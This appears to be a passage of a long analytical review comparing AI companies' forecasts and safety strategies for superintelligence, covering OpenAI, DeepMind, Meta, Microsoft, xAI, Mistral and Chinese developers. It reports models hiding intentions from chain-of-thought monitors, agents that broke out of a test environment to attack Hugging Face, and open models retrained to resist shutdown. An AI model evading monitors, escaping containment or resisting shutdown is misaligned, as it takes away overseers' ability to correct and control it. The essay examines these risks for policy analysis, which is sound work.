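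Since no theory predicts how a model's values will carry over, developers have to watch what it does. OpenAI has mainly bet on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It trains the model based on its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there.

Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He hopes researchers can repair the method, partly by building monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

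He also strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed until it leads to RSI. He bases this on internal results. OpenAI published some measurements of its research speed on the same day, but outsiders can't check the forecast itself. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to RSI and to AI that does alignment research. In his reply to the essay, Mowshowitz took this as proof that developers can choose which abilities to improve, and complained that OpenAI is not trying to avoid RSI. Pachocki says greatly speeding up AI research is the only way for OpenAI to remain at the frontier, but he doesn't claim it is the right choice for the field as a whole.

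He concludes that developers should scale up AI only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He wants the companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until then.

Kahn considers this argument circular, because Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. But the need for defensive AI depends partly on how fast everyone else advances, so a slowdown that included all developers would reduce it. The harder case is OpenAI slowing down alone. Pachocki says the company will do this if necessary, but he doesn't say how he would weigh the risk of weaker defences against the risk of a model that OpenAI can no longer monitor properly.

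### Whether the essay revises the gradual view

One can read the essay as applying what OpenAI has said all along. In 2023 the company thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and said it would significantly change its deployment plans if the risks began to outweigh the benefits. In April 2026 Altman expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious problems before going further. Iterative deployment also depends on learning from each model, and monitoring is one of the main ways OpenAI learns. If monitoring gets worse, the company learns less from each model, so it should take the next step more slowly.

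One can also read it as a retreat from OpenAI's 2025 position, which was that the current system shows how to make the next one safe. Pachocki stresses that smarter models will meet situations increasingly unlike those in their training. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. He also fears that nobody is prepared, which is disappointing nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, since early releases were supposed to prepare people. Control over releases also can't prevent harm that occurs before a release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that broke out of a testing environment.

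The essay agrees in principle with OpenAI's earlier view, since the plan has always included slowing down near recursive self-improvement (RSI). But Pachocki has revised the forecast that made the plan look manageable. He now has doubts about all three of its assumptions: that AI will improve in small steps, that people will see failures clearly, and that they will have time to respond.

### The chief executive and the chief scientist

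Altman's public tone was much lighter than Pachocki's for most of this period. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, he told an interviewer that he was finally thinking about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks before Pachocki's essay, he was still saying that "society and the model will evolve together", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In that interview he worried most that a few companies or people would end up controlling AI. Pachocki shares this worry but writes more about AI that escapes everyone's control.

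Altman and Pachocki have both expressed optimism and concern about AI. In June they jointly proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, and both wrote that automating everything would be dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, Pachocki told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. By September he was warning about such improvements.

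Altman's tone has since moved towards Pachocki's. In November he said it "would be very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that at the end of that month he backed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, a position he admitted was not natural for him. He had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that people can adapt to almost anything, but he now seems to think that AI far beyond human understanding could be an exception.

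## Google DeepMind: how close general intelligence is and what it still lacks

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has usually put human-level AI further off than Altman or Amodei, according to Observer's February article *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He uses the term AGI cautiously, reserving it for a machine that can do everything a human mind can. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Despite his longer timeline, he told an audience at Stanford in June that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, according to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In September he backed Amodei's pacing proposal, as Alberto mentioned in the newsletter *The Algorithmic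 Bridge*.

### A demanding definition

At Davos in January, an interviewer told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone would agree the AGI milestone had more or less passed already. "No, absolutely not," Hassabis replied, in an answer transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). He added that AGI should not become a marketing term. By his standard, AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to produce a theory of physics as original as general relativity, invent a genre of art as Picasso did, and match the physical intelligence of elite athletes. He thought the systems of the time were "nowhere near" this.

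His main argument for setting such a high standard is that human brains have already met it. Einstein and Mozart had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so if a machine can't do what they did, it lacks something that general intelligence includes. He also wants AGI mainly for science, and a system that could only do office work would not help him much to advance physics.

Nobody has ever been both Einstein and Mozart, so a system that met the definition would be far beyond any individual person. Pachocki's doubts about waiting for AI to match people at everything therefore apply to this argument too. The definition is a reasonable goal for a research laboratory, but it is a poor guide for governments.

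Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test", which is reported in two versions. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an AI that knew only the science of 1901 would have to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. In Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), the cut-off is 1911 and the goal is general relativity.

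Both versions would be hard to run fairly. There is much less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data. The wording of the question could also give the answer away. If researchers ask what follows when everyone measures the same speed for light, they have already done some of Einstein's work for the model. Hassabis thinks finding the right question is harder than answering it, so a proper test would have to let the AI find the question itself.

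### What he says is missing

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, and normally stop adjusting them before release. Hassabis describes the result as "kind of frozen". A released model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but it doesn't learn from its work as a new employee would. He calls this missing ability continual learning. Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that Hassabis wants systems that learn from experience and adapt to each user and task.

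Memory is a related problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, and developers have mostly responded by enlarging it. Hassabis would prefer a model that stores only what is important, as he says the brain does (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He also says models plan well over short periods but not over long ones.

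He also complains that models are inconsistent, or "jagged". They can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong if someone phrases the question unusually. Human experts rarely fail at easy problems in their own field. The last missing ability he lists is original invention, especially in science.

Hassabis thinks AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs", though he says larger versions of existing methods might be enough. He has no doubt that large models will be a key component of AGI, so he rejects AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end. In November, DeepMind's Genewein listed continual learning, modelling the surrounding world, making decisions and forming new concepts as continuing weaknesses. According to *Что будет после AGI*, he wrote that researchers disagree on whether existing designs can overcome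 them.

In October Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI from the five to ten years he gave in January to two to three years, but kept roughly the same definition. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes his growing confidence partly to progress in agents, which he has called a practice run for AGI. Good agents are evidence of better planning, but weak evidence that a machine could invent general relativity. Hassabis has also admitted using some urgent language to get governments and economists to prepare, which is a reason to discount his tone a little. But he also told his own staff in August that AGI felt "close at hand", so he is not saying it only for governments.

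Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about large models, complained when Hassabis first moved his dates forward in the spring. Marcus accepts the January definition and thinks AI will not meet it this decade. His complaint is stronger now, because getting from a system "nowhere near" AGI in January to AGI by 2029 would take remarkable progress. The definition may instead have become less demanding. 澎湃新闻 gives the October definition as all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which may or may not include an athlete's control of the body.

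### Approximate continuity

DeepMind's safety researchers use a less demanding definition of general intelligence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This standard does not require creativity on the level of Picasso's. They consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and they see no fundamental barrier to AI exceeding human ability.

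Google DeepMind researchers also think it plausible that AI will automate enough research to set off a runaway loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI). To plan for this, they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. This assumption is more precise than OpenAI's use of "continuous" progress, which MIRI criticised as vague, and it does not limit how much AI can improve in a year.

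A simplified formula shows the difference. If capability C depends on inputs I, and inputs change over time t, then

dC/dt = (dC/dI) × (dI/dt)

Approximate continuity means that the first factor on the right, the capability gained from a little more input, stays moderate. It doesn't limit the second factor, how fast inputs grow. Suppose each doubling of inputs brings one modest improvement. If inputs double every six months, developers get two improvements a year. If automated research makes inputs double every week, developers get 52. The assumption holds in both cases, but in the second, developers have only a week to study each new system.

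The safety strategy depends on the assumption in two ways. Developers can test their methods on each generation of AI and find mistaken assumptions before the next one arrives, and they need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. Under DeepMind's policy on misuse, researchers set a level of ability at which a model could, for example, seriously help someone attack critical infrastructure. They then test for that level and forecast when models will reach it, so that protections are ready in time. Until then, the company can argue that a model is safe because it can't do the harm. Shah and colleagues admit that a single leap from chatbots to AI that makes all human work obsolete would very likely cause some major problem that nobody foresaw.

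Hassabis's forecast fits awkwardly with the strategy's assumption of approximate continuity. If AGI needs one or two big breakthroughs, one of them might produce a large gain from a small amount of extra research, which the assumption rules out. The first version of a new method may instead work badly and improve over several generations, leaving time for tests. But anyone who expects big breakthroughs should be less confident in approximate continuity than someone who expects existing methods to suffice.

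Continual learning would also make pre-release tests less reliable. Developers can now assume that a model's weights will stay the same after release, but a model that kept learning in use would come to differ from the one they tested. Shah and colleagues leave "goal drift", in which an AI system's aims change over time, to future work. That was sensible when weights stayed fixed after release, but it would be one of the first things to revisit if Hassabis got the breakthrough he wants in continual learning.

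Smooth progress in AI can also look sudden to users. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Tests of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, so evaluators can catch the jump only if they test whole tasks.

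If testing misses a problem, Shah and colleagues' second line of defence is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and restricting what it can access. They don't expect human supervisors to manage this alone once AI systems become much more capable than people, so they would use AI to help with oversight. If progress accelerated, AI might also have to take over more of the safety work. This makes sense if new generations of AI arrive only days apart, but people would then be relying on AI systems to check other AI systems when they had the least time to verify those checks themselves.

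### Differences of emphasis within Google

Hassabis's successor at DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, believes the feedback loop has begun in its loose form. At the end of November he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had helped Google release better models faster, and that people would continue to oversee the process, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), pointed out that he gave no figure for the effect and that Gemini cannot develop its successor alone. Without a figure, nobody outside Google can tell how much time AI saves its researchers.

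At a conference in August, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on AI, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. He said that current revenue can't justify the spending and warned of a possible "air pocket", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Alphabet alone expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. If Sekhon is right, investors are funding the same self-accelerating process that DeepMind's safety researchers worry will leave too little time to react.

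Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put more weight on customers in his August memo to staff, which Google published on its blog and Free Press Journal reproduced in *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. Pichai wrote that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users and that developers and businesses wanted Google's models. He also repeated Hassabis's remark that the company stands in the "foothills of the singularity", but did not explain how a company should run an ordinary product business in those conditions.

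These statements don't strictly contradict one another, since AI can speed up research and sell well while still lacking continual learning. They also suit the speakers' jobs. Investors feared in August that Google was falling behind, partly because its flagship model had missed a planned June launch, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*, and news of self-improving models helps reassure them. A strict definition of AGI is also convenient for a company whose rivals claim to have reached it. However, Hassabis set out his definition eight months before Brockman made that claim for OpenAI. Hassabis also promotes Google himself, and wrote in his August memo that it had "all the ingredients to lead".

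Google has also invested in Discovery Loop, a start-up founded by its former chief scientist Jeff Dean. The start-up will build models that improve themselves with little or no human help, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Kavukcuoglu's promise of human oversight covers DeepMind, but it is unclear whether a similar promise covers Discovery Loop.

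### Whether the results of 2026 have overtaken the list

One objection to Hassabis's view is that AI has already done much of what he said it couldn't. In late November, Mowshowitz's newsletter reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Google's models were producing proofs too. Hassabis had partly answered this objection in January, when he said that no number of solved problems would amount to true invention, which requires proposing a breakthrough conjecture. The reported proof doesn't meet that standard, because Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

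That makes it unfair to accuse Hassabis of changing his standard after the fact, but solving and inventing overlap more than he suggests. Mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to solve an old problem, so a proof can contain the originality he is looking for. Specialists will have to judge whether this proof does.

He also dismisses high scores on fixed sets of questions as narrow optimisation, according to QbitAI's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). That criticism is fair for tests developers can prepare for, but less so for ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzles. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that ordinary engineering around a model can offset some memory weaknesses. However, remembering earlier reasoning during a puzzle is much easier than learning a job over a year, and Astra's weights did not change.

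The complaint about consistency has held up best. Mowshowitz wrote in the same newsletter that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found that models wrote better detective fiction when she asked them to predict the next scene of a book than when she asked them to write one. This is very close to Hassabis's example of elementary maths, because the models have the ability but how well they use it depends on how they are asked. However, this was only one person's experiment, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, writes very well. Piper also said Gemini sometimes suggested follow-up experiments she hadn't thought of, which is weak evidence against the claim that AI can't ask good questions.

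Uneven performance is a good reason to deny that today's AI meets Hassabis's definition, but it offers little reassurance about safety. DeepMind tests for misuse by checking for particular dangerous abilities, and a model that writes poor detective stories could still be excellent at hacking.

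## Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue mostly about when AI will surpass people and how carefully to approach that point. The other six developers tend to care more about who will have AI and what they will use it for, though this is least true of xAI. Meta wants to give everyone their own powerful AI, Microsoft wants to build systems with deliberate limits, and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download many of their models. Meta and Microsoft have explained their views in essays. xAI's Elon Musk mostly argues in posts and interviews, and DeepSeek's founder has given very few interviews.

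### Meta's personal superintelligence

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He thought the open question was what to direct it towards, and proposed giving each person a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them with whatever they choose to pursue, including being a better friend.

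Zuckerberg says that two hundred years ago 90% of people farmed to survive, and that as technology made people more productive, more of them could choose what to do. He credits progress in science, health and culture to people following their own aspirations. By contrast, he says, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output".

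The best reason to agree with Zuckerberg is that a dole leaves people dependent on whoever pays it, however generous it is. People also know things about their own lives that no central planner could find out. But he does not name the rivals he has in mind, and OpenAI would be a poor example, since Pachocki also wants a "personal AGI" for everyone.

Zuckerberg presents personal empowerment and the replacement of "large swaths of society" as alternatives, although the same system could easily bring about both. If an accountant and all her clients each had a personal superintelligence, she could do a week's work in an hour, but her clients would no longer need her to do it.

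It is also unclear how much a personal superintelligence would belong to its user. Zuckerberg expects people to rely on devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do all day. If the AI runs on Meta's computers, Meta can change the AI's price or the advice it gives. Meta's social media feeds are already highly personalized, and Altman considers such feeds misaligned. Zuckerberg also predicts that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", which would suit Meta because it earns its money from social networks.

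Open weights would give people more control, because they could run the AI themselves. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could hold off attackers because they would have more computing power. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that the company might release less openly. Caution is easy to justify, but the more Meta holds back, the more people will have to subscribe to its own service to get "personal superintelligence".

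### Alexandr Wang's warnings

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, was much more worried in an essay he posted on 22 November 2026. His reasoning begins in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model started solving the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang thought those problems required far more intellectual ability than most engineers and businesspeople need at work. AI still could not do those people's jobs, so he concluded that it lacked context, practical skill and knowledge of particular fields, but not intelligence. Over the next two years AI improved in these areas and became much better at coding, hacking and working as an agent.

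Wang applies the same reasoning to the Riemann Hypothesis, which he thinks may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have devised. If AI can help prove it, he argues, then lack of intelligence no longer prevents AI from greatly surpassing people in every field. He says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", in a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He considers AI research less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so he expects AI to automate that research too, and then to speed up work in biology, weapons and economics.

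Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*.

Wang's inference from this is more doubtful, because he assumes that any system capable of the hardest intellectual tasks can also do all the easier ones. AI has not developed that way. Hassabis still finds it "jagged", and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, points to weaknesses in self-driving and robotics, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026).

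Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures. Much AI research has a similar advantage because researchers can quickly score a new training method. Wang's prediction is therefore more convincing there than in economics. In medicine, "experimentation" could take most of the time, since doctors testing a cancer drug may have to follow patients for years.

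Wang calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal points out that he doesn't say whether Meta is on it. In a follow-up post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he says Meta delayed its Muse model for months for safety reasons. He adds that Zuckerberg has called on all developers, including Meta, to spend "the vast majority" of their computing power on serving people and customers instead of on recursive self-improvement.

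The proposal to limit the share of computing power used for self-improvement follows naturally from personal superintelligence, and Meta would give up less than most of its rivals because it has billions of users to serve. The limit is a fairly weak safety measure. If a company caps self-improvement at 10% of its computing power and its total then grows tenfold, self-improvement can use as much computing power as the whole company had before. A limit on the absolute amount would work better, but it would be much harder to get companies to accept.

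### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI. He shares Wang's fear of AI that improves itself without limits, and made it the basis of Microsoft's plans a year earlier. Suleyman (2025) argues in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that people would have to contain and align such a system constantly and forever, because it would never stop changing, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to help. He says nobody he has met in industry, research or policy has a reassuring answer to how they would do this.

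Suleyman therefore wants to build "humanist superintelligence" instead, by which he means very capable systems that work on particular problems, mostly within a single domain, with real limits on their autonomy. He would put avoiding harm ahead of speed, and told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

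Limits like these could make AI safer. A system that only diagnoses illness does not need the ability to hack computers, persuade voters or design its successor. Evaluators can test it on a fairly limited range of tasks, and its mistakes are likely to affect only the hospital. Suleyman believes such systems could deliver almost all the benefits of superintelligence without the most extreme risks.

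Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors managed about 20%. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because the doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks. A bigger problem for his argument is that MAI-DxO relies on a general-purpose model rather than a narrow one. The software makes the model work through a case as a panel of doctors would, and Microsoft got its best result using OpenAI's o3. MAI-DxO is therefore good evidence that a company can put a general model to a narrow use, but not that anyone can get superhuman medicine without first building a general model, with all the other abilities that come with it.

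Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn and get things done, which doesn't seem limited to any particular domain. The companion sounds a lot like Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence, though Suleyman stresses that it should push back when that is in the user's interest and support human relationships instead of replacing them.

Microsoft was also trying to catch up. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted that the project followed a renegotiation of the company's deal with OpenAI, which had previously kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. It is easier for a company to promise restraint when it is behind. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster, so a company that limits itself could lose. He thinks solving this will require companies and governments to coordinate. Bishop's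 *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since welcomed "deliberate pacing".

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house MAI models. The code ranks above the instructions of the business that deploys a model, which rank above the user's. Neither the business nor the user can override the code's requirements on human control, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). A model must let people interrupt it, correct it or shut it down, and stay within the scope they have authorised.

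Models should also abandon a task they can't finish without breaking a rule, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). In one of Microsoft's test scenarios, a model has to stop a file transfer and leave the completed steps in place unless asked to undo them, even if undoing them might seem helpful.

Suleyman called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot" in a Reuters interview published in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. A model that followed Microsoft's code would not have taken part, but getting models to follow it is difficult, as OpenAI found with the values it had taught its agents. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code. It plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's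 new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The examples published with its first tests are fictional conversations generated by one of Microsoft's models, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave over days of real work.

Microsoft says its models must not communicate in ways that people can't readily understand, either in their chain of thought or with other AI systems. If the unwritten reasoning that worries Pachocki turns out to work better, Microsoft will have to accept weaker models or change this rule. InfoCom reports that the company is prepared to give up some generality, autonomy or capability for safety, which is an unusually direct admission that it may have to trade one for the other.

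The code applies only to Microsoft's in-house MAI models, which the company offers as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it has relied on for years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*. A customer who finds an MAI model too restrained can choose another company's model.

Microsoft and Anthropic also disagree about whether AI could have interests of its own. Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, while Microsoft says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Microsoft, quoted in ITPro, argues that the science is far from settled but that training AI to imitate consciousness would make it harder to control. That is a sensible reason not to build AI that claims to have feelings, but if the science is unsettled, Microsoft can't be sure that its models have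 no feelings.

### xAI: alarm and rapid building

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI a few months later. He expects superintelligence very soon and has repeatedly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% or more. He has also built some of the world's largest computing clusters to train Grok.

These positions are consistent if AI is coming whatever Musk does and his own version would be safer. In April 2023 he argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. He also thinks it is dangerous to train AI to say things it has reason to believe are false. This argument is stronger, because a model that learns to deceive people for the sake of politeness or politics might also deceive the people trying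 to correct it.

Curiosity offers much less protection, since scientists often harm the laboratory mice they are curious about. Musk's approach also depends on the people who instruct the model. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. If one employee could do that, an owner could too, and training Grok to seek the truth would not necessarily prevent it.

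Musk's reason for competing resembles Anthropic's, but Amodei has described how a careful company could change its rivals' behaviour, while Musk relies more on Grok itself turning out well. In November 2026 he endorsed Wang's warning, as he had Amodei's call for a slowdown. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

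### Mistral's case for many systems

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, doubts that AGI is a sensible goal. He told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI. He sees AI models more as software that organisations should adapt to their own needs, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models so that organisations can adapt them.

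A French bank, for example, could train one of these models on its own documents and run it on its own machines. It would not have to send customers' data to an American company, and no supplier could suddenly withdraw the model. This arrangement may also be safer, because one company's bad decision does less damage if thousands of organisations run different systems that they understand and control. The benefit shrinks if they all adapt the same model, because they may share its flaws.

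Mensch has a good point about the religious tone of some AI essays, but AI doesn't have to be godlike to do most office work or to find new ways to attack a power grid. His approach could also fail commercially. If a single general model outperforms a bank's specialised one at the bank's own tasks, the bank will be tempted to switch, and the world could drift back towards a few large systems without anyone wanting it to. Mistral can't match the spending of the biggest American companies, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding this.

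In June 2025 Mensch told The Times of London that he worried about people losing skills as they relied more on AI, and he wanted designers to keep users actively involved. Loss of skills is a smaller danger than those that worry Amodei or Suleyman, but it doesn't require further progress in AI.

### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has no such doubts about the goal. At the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 he said that AGI was now certain to arrive and would be only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. He described three stages:

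1. AI learns from recorded human knowledge and develops general reasoning.
2. AI acts in the world by using tools and writing software, while people set the goals. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage.
3. AI learns directly from raw data about the physical world and improves itself, for example by redesigning its own training, until it surpasses people.

Wu argued for the third stage on the grounds that human writing contains only what people have already noticed and worked out, while an AI that learned from raw data could find patterns nobody has described. He expected superintelligence to multiply people's intellectual power as electricity multiplied their physical power. His stages help describe progress, but they do not explain how people would control an AI that redesigns its own training.

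Wu also favours open weights, and wants Alibaba's Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. Google gave Android away and made money from the services people used on it. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it too can profit when businesses build on its free models and rent its machines to run them.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of business. He thought keeping a disruptive technology secret gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that its lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning.

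Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, was much gloomier at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. According to Reuters, he said he was very positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society. He expected AI to help people in the short term, threaten jobs within five to ten years, and perhaps take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He thought technology companies would then have to act as society's defenders.

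Chen, a researcher speaking on a conference panel, was not necessarily giving the company's position. His suggestion is also hard to reconcile with Liang's approach, because once DeepSeek has published a model's weights, it can't slow their use to protect jobs. It could still warn people, or support taxes and retraining, but these are mostly tasks for governments.

### Sharing AI and limiting it

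Most of these companies care more about how widely people can use AI than about which company reaches a threshold first. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expects adoption to take decades, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft president says AI’s future should be shaped by people*. If he is right, reaching the threshold a few months early will not matter much. But a company can let a billion people use its AI while keeping all the control. Meta's glasses would be an example. Open weights give people control too, including the ability to use the AI in ways the developer never wanted.

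Open weights are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's limits on autonomy. Microsoft can enforce its rules on human control because it decides how its models run. If it published their weights, someone could retrain a model to resist shutdown, and Microsoft could not prevent it. Mensch could fairly reply that Microsoft's guarantee depends on Microsoft itself, because a company that can switch off everyone's AI for safety reasons can also do so when a government tells it to.

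Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that defenders with more computing power can hold off attackers with similar models holds in some cases. A large software company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its products before a small criminal gang exploits them. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because an attacker has to succeed only once and having more computing power doesn't get people vaccinated. This suggests that developers should decide whether to release a model's weights based on what that model can do, rather than favoring or opposing open weights in general.

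The sharpest conflict over autonomy is between Alibaba and Microsoft, because Wu's third stage is close to what Suleyman wants to avoid. Releasing such a system openly would make the problem worse, because anyone with enough computing power could let it keep improving itself. An agreement to limit self-improvement would therefore have to include the companies that publish their weights. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that supporters of open weights were far less keen on a slowdown than the leading Western developers.

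## How soon: the companies' dated forecasts and how they have fared

Executives at frontier AI companies have said when they expect very capable AI, and as of December 2026 some of those dates have passed. Most of these forecasts are personal, made in essays, interviews and posts. Anthropic also has an official forecast, and in late 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, knew of no other AI company that had one. In March 2025, Anthropic told a White House consultation that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025).

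It is hard to tell how firmly Anthropic meant this, because it and Amodei gave differing versions of the forecast. In its online summary of the submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect" instead of "could", narrowed the date to late 2026 or early 2027, and credited the forecast to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay had said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, a forecast that is almost impossible to get wrong. In the same month as the summary, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or maybe four years, a range running to 2029, and put his confidence at 70 or 80%.

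The table lists the main dated forecasts, with intervals such as "six to twelve months" converted into calendar dates.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Target | Due | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (xAI) | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | "Probably" |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | "Could" in the submission, "expect" in the summary |
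| Amodei (Anthropic) | March 2025 | AI at the level of Nobel winners in many fields, able to do any remote work | 2027 to 2029 | 70 or 80% |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code; then essentially all of it | June to September 2025; March 2026 | "I think"; "may" |
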